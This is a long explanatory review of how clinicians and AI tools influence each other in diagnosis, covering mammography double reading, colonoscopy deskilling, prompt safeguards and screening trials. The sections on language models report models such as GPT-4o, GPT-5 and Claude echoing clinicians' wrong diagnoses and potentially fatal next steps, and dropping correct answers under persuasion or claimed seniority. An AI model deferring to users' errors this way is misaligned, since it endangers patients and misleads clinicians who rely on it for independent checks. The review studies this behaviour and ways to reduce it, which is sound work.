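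One reason to show the AI's marks during the reading is speed. According to *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, several studies found that radiologists read chest CTs faster this way and performed only slightly worse. But the guide describes the evidence as limited and the results as varied, and many of the studies tested only one task. Performance may drop more when a radiologist must also look for fractures, enlarged lymph nodes and heart disease while the marks draw her attention to lung nodules.

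Marks can also help by directing attention. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance*, four radiologists in a UK lung cancer screening trial read scans alone or after a radiographer had marked possible nodules. With the marks, they found 90.8% of the nodules instead of 77.5%, and their average reading time fell from 9.1 to 7.2 minutes per scan. False detections nearly doubled, from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan, though the paper calls the increase small.

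People made the marks, but software could direct attention in the same way. Radiologists who read unaided first would give up the time saved. They could still find the missed nodules when the marks appeared, but only if they were willing to reopen a case they thought they had finished. The veterinary radiologists were rarely willing to do that.

### What happens when two humans read the same mammogram

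Breast screening programmes have decades of experience with second opinions. In many European countries, two readers examine every mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Some programmes hide the first reader's decision from the second, a practice called blinding, and others leave it visible. A second reader who can see the first reader's decision is in the same position as an AI that has received the clinician's diagnosis.

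*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blinded and unblinded second reading in 1.12 million women at 43 English screening centres. Among women attending their first screening, unblinded second readers recalled an estimated 74.7% of those the first reader had recalled, and blinded second readers recalled 69.8%. When the first reader had not recalled a woman, second readers recalled about 2.3% whether or not they were blinded. Unblinded second readers seem to have copied some decisions to recall but not decisions to clear.

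In England, a third reader or a group settles disagreements between the two readers, a step called arbitration. When a second reader copies a mistaken recall, there is no disagreement to settle, and the woman usually goes straight for tests. This resembles a false confirmation. Among women whom the first reader recalled, the two readers disagreed in 38.6% of cases with blinding and 33.0% without it, so blinding produced about 56 more disagreements to arbitrate per 1,000 such women.

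After arbitration, centres recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader was blinded and 4.16% when the reader was not. Of the women recalled, 22.1% and 20.6% respectively had cancer. The centres found cancer in almost the same share of all women screened, 0.88% with blinding and 0.86% without.

Blinding may not fully explain the lower recall rate. First readers, who have no earlier decision to copy, also recalled fewer women in centres where second readers were blinded, possibly because those centres had more experienced staff or different patients. But the results were similar in the six centres that used both practices, and a general difference between centres would not easily explain why second readers changed their behaviour only after the first reader had recalled a woman.

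Blinding had a different effect in the Netherlands. Cooper and colleagues describe a study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues in which the programme recalled every woman about whom the readers disagreed. Sensitivity was higher with blinding than without it (83.1% versus 75.5%), but so was the share of women who had false alarms (2.6% versus 2.2%). Independent readers disagree more often, and each extra disagreement led to a recall under the Dutch rule, whereas in England an arbiter could dismiss the weaker cases.

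A hospital that keeps the clinician's and the AI's opinions independent still has to decide what to do when they differ. If it investigates every disagreement, it will probably find more disease and order more unnecessary tests. If it has a third person arbitrate, it can avoid some of those tests, but this takes the arbiter's time, and the arbiter may dismiss a correct warning.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* shows that an independent opinion can add false alarms as well as find more cancers. In 99,013 Dutch screening examinations, the first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. Blinded second readers recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers. The other 530 women had extra tests that found no cancer, which is about six or seven false alarms for each additional cancer.

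### Do readers follow the prescribed order?

A rule against looking at another reader's opinion works only if readers follow it. In Scotland, the second reader of a mammogram starts blinded but can choose to see the first reader's opinion. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 sets of mammograms read under this system. Second readers agreed with the first reader more often when the first reader was more experienced, and less often when they themselves were more experienced.

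The hospital's data did not show which second readers had looked at the first reader's opinion, so the evidence is indirect. If neither reader sees the other's opinion, the two should agree about equally often whichever of them reads first. De Vries and colleagues could test this for ten readers, and for four of them, how often they agreed with the same partners depended on who read first. The most likely explanation is that some second readers looked at the first opinion and gave it more weight when it came from a senior colleague.

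De Vries and colleagues found no link between a pair's level of agreement and the number of cancers it detected. This is only mildly reassuring, because the figures for some pairs were based on few cases and the study did not count cancers that appeared between screening rounds. A pair with an agreement score of 0.8 (where 1 is perfect) also sent 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to the arbiter than a pair with a score of 0.4. The smaller workload gives a busy service a reason to tolerate close agreement.

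Dutch screening once relied on a similar rule. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* reports that second readers aimed not to see the first opinion before deciding. Full blinding would have been too complex with the system of the time, so the programme planned to introduce it with digital mammography. The English software that Cooper and colleagues studied could replace the first reader's decision with the word "Entered". A second reader could still search the paper notes for the decision, but few would have had time.

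Readers described as independent may not have been blinded. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers "independently reviewed" mammograms that already showed the annotations of a human or AI first reader. The researchers showed the annotations to study how second readers respond to them, but agreement in such a workflow is weaker evidence than agreement between blinded readers.

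Hospitals that use AI for a second look face the same problem. A radiologist with 60 scans waiting can open the AI's marks first and still describe her reading as unaided. To prevent this, the software would have to hide the marks until she has saved her own reading, and record when she opens them. With a language model, the hospital would also need a record of what she typed before the model's first answer.

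### Does unaided skill decline?

An independent first read is less useful if the clinician has become worse at reading without AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Sánchez describes a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after AI came into routine use. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648.

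The 19 doctors were experienced, so the drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to reflect poor training. But the researchers did not randomize who worked with AI or when. Patients may have differed between the two periods, and so may the reasons for choosing an unaided procedure once AI was available. Sánchez treats the finding as an early signal.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the procedures in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This is simpler than counting procedures that found adenomas, which need a laboratory test to identify.

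| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. When Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same before and after AI (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). Part of the improvement appears to remain in the table's figures for the last phase, but the mix of doctors had changed by then. Three of the seven performed no more than 25 procedures each in that phase, and doctors who had found more polyps from the start performed most of the rest.

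Among the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial can't exclude a decline nearly as large as the Polish one. The Polish doctors also did their unaided procedures while AI was in routine use around them, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Both results could be correct if skill dips when people expect help and recovers after some practice without it.

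Neither study tested whether regular unaided reads preserve skill. The Norwegian doctors kept the AI running throughout the inspection, so they got no practice at unaided first reads during that phase. A clinician-first workflow would provide that practice with every case, but a doctor who knows that software will check her work may search less carefully on her first read.

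## Which other safeguards reduce echoing or over-reliance?

Several safeguards have reduced echoing or over-reliance in experiments, and the easiest to apply is a sentence telling the model that the clinician is unsure. Unlike an independent read, these safeguards let the model and the clinician see each other's opinions, and are meant to change how much weight each gives the other. If they reduce that weight too much, the model may ignore clinicians' corrections as well as their mistakes, and the clinician may reject good advice from the AI. Judging a safeguard therefore requires measuring both the errors it prevents and the correct advice it leads the model or clinician to reject, but many experiments report only the errors prevented.

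### Telling the model that the clinician may be wrong

Lopez and colleagues tested three changes to the prompt on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In one, the model's instructions described the user as an inexperienced clinician. In another, the clinician's opinion began with "I am not confident in my reasoning". The third combined the two.

A misleading opinion had lowered the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 10.4 percentage points for GPT-5 and 2.9 points for Gemini. Each of the three changes eliminated this loss. Claude included the correct diagnosis in 70.5% of answers when it worked alone, 67.3% after an ordinary misleading opinion, and 73.0% after a misleading opinion that began with the statement of doubt. An expert's opinion still helped all three models, so on this measure the statement prevented errors without losing the benefit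 of correct advice.

However, the correct diagnosis often returned to the list but not to first place. After a misleading opinion, Claude ranked the correct diagnosis first in 43.0% of answers with the statement of doubt and 35.9% without it, but GPT-5 and Gemini improved little or not at all. The doctor in the chest pain case already had aortic dissection fifth on her list, so she needed it ranked higher.

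The table shows the average percentage of harmful next steps that the three models repeated from the misleading opinion.

| Potential harm | In any of 20 runs, original prompt | In any of 20 runs, changed prompts | In most runs, original prompt | In most runs, changed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 53.1 | 20.7 | 23.2 | 2.8 |
| Moderate | 53.5 | 19.0 | 24.2 | 1.2 |
| Severe | 31.1 | 23.5 | 7.7 | 0.5 |
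| Death | 29.6 | 23.5 | 3.7 | 2.9 |

The prompt changes helped least with the most dangerous steps. GPT-5 repeated 11 of the 27 potentially fatal steps in at least one run with the original prompt, and between 10 and 14 with the changed prompts. Claude did better, and with any of the changes it no longer repeated a potentially fatal step in most of its runs.

Lopez and colleagues suggest that software should ask clinicians to flag their uncertainty and then pass it on to the model. But a doctor who is confidently wrong won't flag anything, and she is most at risk of having the model confirm her mistake. A hospital could instead add a statement of uncertainty to every opinion, since the statement did not cancel the benefit of expert opinions.

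Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, found that casting doubt on the clinician can make a model less accurate when the clinician is right. They gave three models 308 exam-style questions, each with five possible answers, and told the models which answer a clinician had chosen. When the clinician was wrong, GPT-4o still answered correctly 70.2% of the time if the clinician was a medical student and 64.9% if the clinician was a specialist in the field. When the clinician was right, a student's answer lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 3.2 percentage points compared with no opinion, while a specialist's answer raised it by 10.1 points.

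Calling the clinician a student instead of a specialist produced about five more right answers for every 100 wrong suggestions from the clinician, but about 13 fewer for every 100 correct ones. Claude Sonnet 5 showed almost the same trade-off. The loss matters even though the clinician already has the right answer, because a model that disagrees with her may change her mind.

Claims that a physician had a better record also made GPT-4o accept more of her advice, both right and wrong. When told that she had been wrong in all nine previous cases, it gave up 0.6% of its right answers for her wrong ones and accepted 3.4% of her corrections. When told that she had been right in all nine, it gave up 12.0% of its right answers and accepted 59.1% of her corrections.

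Lopez and colleagues may have found no such drawback because their models saw a full list of diagnoses and next steps, which a model can assess on its merits, whereas these models usually saw only an answer. Giving reasons made up for low status. GPT-4o accepted 58.0% of a student's corrections when the student gave valid reasons, compared with 36.4% of a specialist's when the specialist gave none. But invented reasons also swayed GPT-4o, which abandoned 31.2% of its right answers after a plausible argument for a wrong one, and 1.2% when the user named the wrong answer without an argument. It resisted wrong answers better here than in Lopez and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because exam questions have clearer answers than difficult published cases.

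When three physicians unanimously favoured a wrong answer, GPT-4o abandoned its right one in 22.0% of cases. Adding to the prompt that a current guideline supported the original answer cut this to 0.7%. But GPT-4o never checked the guideline, and Zhu and colleagues tested this statement only when the original answer was right, so it might protect a wrong answer from correction just as well.

### Asking many times, or for longer

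A language model's answer varies from one run to the next, so a hospital could run each case several times and keep only the suggestions that recur. Lopez and colleagues tried this with their 20 runs per case and kept the next steps that appeared in more than half of them. Across the 21 variants, the share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. The filter kept 73.1% of the experts' helpful steps and removed 20.5%.

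The benefit is smaller for a doctor who would otherwise ask the model only once. If a model repeats a step in 10% of runs, she has a 10% chance of seeing it. But the chance that it appears at least once in 20 runs, and so counts towards the 32.1%, is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰).

The test may also understate how much useful advice the filter removes. The helpful steps in the test came from the clinician, so she already knew any that the filter removed. She most needs the steps she hasn't thought of, and a model influenced by her opinion may suggest them only occasionally. If it recommended a scan of the aorta in six of 20 runs, the filter would delete a suggestion that could save the patient. Software could show such infrequent suggestions separately.

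Filtering removes a model's occasional errors but not those it makes nearly every time, so many potentially fatal steps from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 remained.

Giving a model more time to reason reduces echoing in some model families. Reading the misleading opinion raised GPT-5's overlap with the harmful steps by 15.5 points without reasoning, but by only 4.5 to 6.5 points with reasoning. Lopez and colleagues found no consistent pattern across the other models.

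But reasoning also made GPT-5 harder to correct in disagreements with the simulated clinician. It kept the model from abandoning about 40 correct diagnoses in every 100 disagreements where the model was right, but also from accepting about 60 corrections in every 100 where the clinician was right. At those rates, reasoning helps overall only if the model is right in more than about 60% of disagreements.

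### Giving the diagnosis to a second model

A hospital could also split the work between two models, one that talks to the user and one that makes the diagnosis. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, tested this with simulated patients, not clinicians. They turned 1,273 US medical exam questions into consultations. In the biased version, the patient, played by GPT-4o mini, believed a plausible wrong answer and emphasized the findings that supported it, but still reported the others.

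After three rounds of conversation, either the same model or o1-mini, a reasoning model that read the full transcript, chose one of four answers. The table shows accuracy with biased patients and how many points lower it was than with unbiased patients.

| Model that talked to the patient | Accuracy when it also diagnosed (%) | Accuracy when o1-mini diagnosed (%) | Points lost to bias when it also diagnosed | Points lost to bias when o1-mini diagnosed |
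|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25.0 | 63.7 | 39.0 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 35.5 | 65.8 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5 | 67.2 | 22.0 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.5 | 67.3 | 19.5 | 11.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.8 | 75.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 73.8 | 72.8 | 8.5 | 12.4 |

Handing the diagnosis to o1-mini greatly improved accuracy for the weaker models and slightly reduced it for GPT-4o. But some of the improvement came from o1-mini's greater skill, since the handover also raised accuracy with unbiased patients, by between 2.9 and 17.0 points. Zuo and colleagues report that the design recovered 138.6% of the accuracy Gemini 1.5 Pro had lost to bias, which is above 100% only because it includes that general improvement. The last two columns give a fairer comparison, in which bias lowered accuracy by an average of 20.3 points when one model did everything and 11.2 points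 when o1-mini made the diagnosis.

Separation therefore removed part of the bias, but the rest remained in the transcript. When o1-mini held the whole consultation itself, bias lowered its accuracy only from 87.2% to 85.1%. Its accuracy fell more when it read other models' conversations, and Zuo and colleagues suggest that weaker models reinforce the patient's story while taking the history.

o1-mini working alone was also more accurate than any of the pairs. Zuo and colleagues still favour two models because o1-mini costs more to run and isn't designed for fluent conversation, but they did not measure how well any of the models conversed.

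A hospital could give the second model only the patient's findings, without the clinician's opinion or the first model's replies. This would amount to an independent read, but Zuo and colleagues did not test this version.

The simpler remedies that Zuo and colleagues tested helped less. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised every model's accuracy with biased patients, but only by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Telling them to separate facts from opinions made four of the six models less accurate. Making the models' answers less random gave no reliable protection and lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B's accuracy by another 13.3 points. Zuo and colleagues suggest that once the patient's story has made a wrong answer the most likely one, a less random model settles on it sooner.

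### Making clinicians stop and think

Other safeguards don't change the model but try to stop clinicians from accepting its answer too quickly. Before AI arrived, doctors already used checklists and diagnostic pauses to guard against hasty judgements, and researchers call such techniques cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 lay people.

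Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient richest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others first had to wait 30 seconds, give their own answer, or click a button.

When the AI was wrong, participants in the three forcing designs chose the ingredient it suggested 48% of the time, compared with 64% for participants who saw the advice immediately. The forcing groups chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the advice immediately. People without AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

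Overall accuracy in finding the ingredient hardly changed, at 57% with forcing and 56% without. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, so these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on those questions from about 72% to 67%. Over 100 questions, forcing would prevent about five errors and cause about four others.

The benefit was also larger for participants who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11%. Among the other participants, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Participants also tended to handle wrong advice better with the designs they liked and trusted less, so a hospital that chose software by user ratings might reject the safer version.

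Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing techniques failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric assessments of violence risk. It also cites five studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem unaided. That may explain the failure, since nobody can check a prediction of future violence on the spot, whereas someone who pauses over a photograph can see that the AI has missed the rice.

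Radiology may be better suited to deliberate obstacles that keep readers from accepting AI output too quickly, because the reader can look at the image again. Natali (2026) reports in *Frictional AI* that such obstacles reduced inappropriate reliance among radiology readers without an unacceptable loss of performance.

Some clinicians need help accepting advice rather than resisting it. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) pooled six experiments in which more than 300 medical professionals made a diagnosis and then saw a second opinion from an AI. When the AI contradicted them, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. They seldom gave up a right answer for a wrong one. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, the odds that they kept their mistake were about twice the odds that they corrected it. Spinal X-rays were the main exception. Making most of these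 clinicians more sceptical would have prevented few errors and led them to reject more good advice.

Cabitza and colleagues also report that the professionals relied on the AI appropriately in only 28% of cases, but this figure is low partly because of how they count. When the clinician and the AI are both right, the case counts as appropriate only if the clinician becomes more confident, which is impossible for someone who was already certain. The measure is still useful for detecting mutual deference because, when both are wrong, the case counts as appropriate if the clinician's confidence falls and inappropriate if the false confirmation leaves her as sure as before.

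### Arguing for a rival diagnosis

*Dialogical AI for cognitive bias mitigation in medical diagnosis* (Guiducci, Saulle and colleagues, 2026) attributes physicians' small gains from language models to an "acquiescence problem", in which the models confirm clinicians' hypotheses instead of challenging them. One remedy is software that presents arguments for more than one diagnosis. *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, 2025) describes two versions. In one, a single system presents two diagnoses with a case for each. In the other, two systems present cases for different diagnoses, and the clinician decides between them like a judge.

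In the chest pain case, such software might have shown the doctor the arguments for embolism and dissection side by side, and she would have had to consider why she preferred embolism. But the design helps only if one of the two diagnoses is right. If both are wrong, she reads two persuasive arguments and may feel that she has considered the alternatives.

There is little evidence yet that these designs prevent errors. In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2025) found that contrasting explanations raised users' confidence, particularly in complex cases, and that less experienced users benefited less. A false confirmation can also raise confidence, so higher confidence is not a benefit in itself.

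The best arrangement may also vary by task. In *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025), the arrangement that did best for MRI, X-rays and endoscopy did worse than the traditional one for heart tracings. The arrangement can also matter more than skill. *Process over Skill* (Cabitza, 2026) describes situations in which less proficient clinicians with a better arrangement outperformed more proficient ones with a worse one.

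### Changing who is responsible

Some scholars argue that clinicians would check AI advice more carefully if they bore full responsibility for the result. Liu and Wu (2026) tested this in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They randomly assigned 96 physicians to four groups that received different messages about responsibility. Each physician diagnosed ten cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam. After each diagnosis, the physicians saw GPT-5.2's advice and could revise their answer if the advice differed from it.

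| Message about responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Physician and AI developer share responsibility equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Reminder of responsibility when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Full responsibility made almost no difference. Sharing responsibility equally made physicians' confidence a much worse guide to their accuracy. That group was also less accurate, but the difference could be due to chance. Liu and Wu suggest that people take less care when they share responsibility, but they did not measure how responsible the physicians felt.

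The reminder worked best, apparently because it made physicians more willing to accept corrections. All four groups were about equally accurate before seeing the advice, and physicians who received the reminder changed their diagnoses more often than those who received no message. But the equal-responsibility group also changed its diagnoses more often, without becoming more accurate, so willingness to change can't be the whole explanation. Liu and Wu do not report how many wrong diagnoses physicians corrected or how many right ones they abandoned.

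The 12.5-point improvement needs to be replicated, because the study had only 24 physicians per group and ten exam cases. Liu and Wu also warn that clinicians may start to ignore the reminders after seeing them many times.

The reminder also offers little protection against a mutual deference loop, because the software showed it only when the physician and the AI disagreed, and otherwise went straight to the next case. An AI that echoes the physician disagrees with fewer of her mistakes, so fewer of them would trigger a reminder.

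## What have workflows used with real patients shown?

In breast screening, AI has helped radiologists find more cancers in real patients, and in a group of Kenyan clinics a language model reduced clinicians' errors. None of these projects was designed to detect a mutual deference loop, and in two of the three arrangements the AI could not have been part of one. The arrangements differ mainly in what information the clinician and the AI each had before answering.

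| Arrangement | What the clinician has seen | What the AI has seen | Could the AI echo her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as an independent reader (ScreenTrustCAD) | The mammogram, but no one else's reading | The mammogram | No |
| AI that sorts mammograms and shows its score (MASAI) | The mammogram and the AI's score | The mammogram | No |
| AI that checks the clinician's record (Penda Health) | The patient, and any AI comments so far | The clinician's entries, including her diagnosis | Yes |

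### AI as an independent reader

The ScreenTrustCAD trial added an AI to the usual two readers at a Stockholm hospital. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, report on 55,581 women. Two radiologists and the AI each read every mammogram without seeing the others' findings. If any of the three found something suspicious, two radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. This panel could see the AI's score and the area it had outlined.

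Because all three read every mammogram, the researchers could work out what would have happened with fewer readers.

| First readers | Women sent to the panel | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

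Replacing the second radiologist with the AI would have meant 11 more cancers found and 73 fewer women recalled. The AI alone flagged 19 of the cancers, and the second radiologist alone flagged eight.

The panel recalled women less often when only the AI had flagged them than when only one radiologist had. In a later analysis of 54,991 women from the trial, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025), the panel recalled 4.6% of the 1,886 women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of the 1,858 flagged by just one radiologist. Yet 19 of the AI's flags led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with nine of the flags from a single radiologist.

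The panel knew that two radiologists had already found nothing suspicious in these mammograms. Dembrower and colleagues think this made it more likely to dismiss the AI's flags. If so, the trial may underestimate how many cancers one radiologist and the AI would find together, because a panel in that workflow would know of only one radiologist who had seen nothing. But the AI may also have flagged fainter signs. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the researchers' caution that a low recall rate need not mean mistrust.

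Two later studies also gave panels or reviewers cases that only an AI had flagged. In GEMINI, an evaluation in the Scottish region of Grampian, the AI's opinion stayed hidden until the usual two readers, and an arbiter if needed, had finished. The staff then reviewed the cases that the AI would have recalled and they had not. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. In Germany, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, used an arrangement like the Swedish one. Their AI-only figures in the table are the results for two readers and the AI minus those for two readers alone.

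| Study | Flagged only by the AI | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 |
| GEMINI, Scotland | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 |
| Lehnen and colleagues, Germany | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 |

All three studies found roughly one cancer for every 100 AI-only flags, although the German panel recalled about four times as large a share of the women. This is some evidence that the stricter panels didn't miss cancers by recalling fewer women. But the studies used different software and thresholds, so recalling more women in Sweden or Scotland might still have found more cancers.

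The Scottish reviewers gave specific reasons for most dismissals. In 53.6% of them, earlier mammograms showed no notable change, and in 30.2% the area the AI had marked looked benign. The reviewers spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the cases. Four of the 11 extra cancers were in women whom an arbiter had cleared during routine reading, so the AI's flag led staff to reverse a decision they had made together.

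### What happens to the cancers a panel dismisses?

When the panel dismisses an AI's flag on a mammogram, the woman does not have a biopsy, so a live trial can't show at once whether the AI was right. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using old mammograms from 45,602 women in London whose later diagnoses were known. Pairs of readers settled the disagreements between the original first reader and an AI from Google, but their decisions affected no patients.

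The panels overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Screening had found 13 of these cancers at the time, 28 appeared before the next screening, and 52 were found at the next one. Before the panels met, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that would appear between screenings, about twice the 15.4% that two human readers had flagged. After the panels' decisions, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%.

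Most of the AI's early warnings were therefore overruled in discussion. But in 36 of the 84 overruled cases in which the researchers knew where the cancer was, the AI had marked the wrong place, and a panel could hardly be expected to recall a woman because of a harmless spot in the wrong part of the breast. In another 24, the AI had marked only the cancer. As intended, the panels also raised the share of healthy women correctly cleared from 88.2% to 96.8%.

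These results show the opposite problem from a loop of mutual deference, because the AI could not defer to the radiologists and they rarely deferred to it when it alone flagged a mammogram. The results also show why a hospital would want its AI to be independent. In the ScreenTrustCAD analysis, one radiologist and the AI both flagged 632 mammograms that the other radiologist had passed, and 61 of these women turned out to have cancer. The two radiologists both flagged 629 that the AI had passed, and only nine of these women had cancer. The panel nevertheless recalled 57.2% of the women flagged by two radiologists and only 38.6% of those flagged by a radiologist and the AI.

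Two radiologists with similar training may be misled by the same harmless features, so a second radiologist adds less than an AI that reads the image differently. An AI that had seen the first radiologist's opinion could lose that advantage. The comparison is limited because the researchers could count cancers only in women whom the panel recalled. However, the panel recalled fewer of the women flagged by a radiologist and the AI than of those flagged by two radiologists, so uncounted cancers are unlikely to explain the gap.

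### AI that shows its score first

In the Swedish MASAI trial, the AI influenced the radiologists before they opened the mammogram. It gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the score appeared in the radiologist's worklist and again beside the image. For scores of 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologist was supposed to display only after a first look. Any second reader could also see the first reader's assessment.

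A computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to this workflow or to two readers without AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the AI group's cancers and recalls in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Interval cancers are those that appear after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

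| Outcome | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In a screening trial, radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings than when two radiologists read each scan without AI. The rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, was 0.88 times the rate without AI (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's standard for being no worse than two readers, but it doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers. The results are very good news for screening programmes short of radiologists.

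Lång and colleagues designed the workflow "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They did not want the radiologists to stay independent of the AI, and their results do not show that they did. The approach works as long as the AI's scores are good. A radiologist who knows that a mammogram has a low score should be slower to recall the woman, which prevents false alarms, and one who knows that the score is high should look more closely.

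Lång and colleagues concluded from the unchanged rate of false positives that the scores had not caused harmful automation bias. But the rate would also stay the same if high scores led to 50 extra false alarms and low scores prevented 50, even though the AI had changed 100 decisions. The false-positive rate can also reflect only errors of commission, while errors of omission would appear among the interval cancers, especially in women with low scores, because a single radiologist read their mammograms already expecting to find nothing.

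ScreenTrustCAD shows that overall results reveal little about whether radiologists judge independently of the AI. If every first reader in the study had copied the AI, the hospital would have found 246 cancers instead of 250 and recalled 861 women instead of 1,629. An administrator would have seen no sign in these totals that the radiologists had stopped using their own judgement.

There is evidence that MASAI's radiologists did not follow the AI blindly. They had instructions to recall every woman with a score in about the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet Hernström and colleagues report that they recalled only 38.9% of these women. Radiologists were therefore willing to reject a very high score, but this does not show whether they were equally willing to reject a low one, which is the more worrying question.

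The radiologists' trust in the AI may also have grown during the trial. The AI group found 20% more cancers than the other group among the first 80,000 women and 29% more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to use the AI and trusted it more after seeing the results of women they had recalled. Radiologists soon hear when a recall after a high score finds a cancer, but a cancer missed after a low score may take up to two years to appear. Lång and colleagues warned that over-reliance on the AI could develop over time.

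The trial's data could show how the AI's scores influenced radiologists. The AI never analysed the control group's mammograms, but the researchers planned to store them. If they ran the same AI on those mammograms, they could compare how often radiologists recalled women with a score of 3, for example, when they knew the score and when they didn't. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and a die roll before each session decided which group they read, so differences between readers should largely cancel out. Comparisons at the lower scores would need particular care, because the workflow also replaced two readers with one for those mammograms.

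### A language model that checks the record

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its clinicians used AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o that checks the electronic record for mistakes as they fill it in. A green signal means the model found no problem, a yellow one offers advice the clinician can choose to read, and a red one marks a serious concern the clinician has to look at.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool across 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. In a sample of visits rated by independent physicians, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so for every 100 diagnostic errors made by clinicians without the tool, those with it made about 84. Several of the researchers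 worked for OpenAI, which makes the model the tool uses.

AI Consult is given the clinician's diagnosis so that it can check it. It could therefore agree with a wrong diagnosis and show her a green signal. This is harder to notice than a ranked list that repeats her diagnosis, since the model adds nothing for her to read. But a model asked to look for mistakes may agree less often than one asked for its own opinion. The fall in errors suggests that the model challenged clinicians usefully in many visits.

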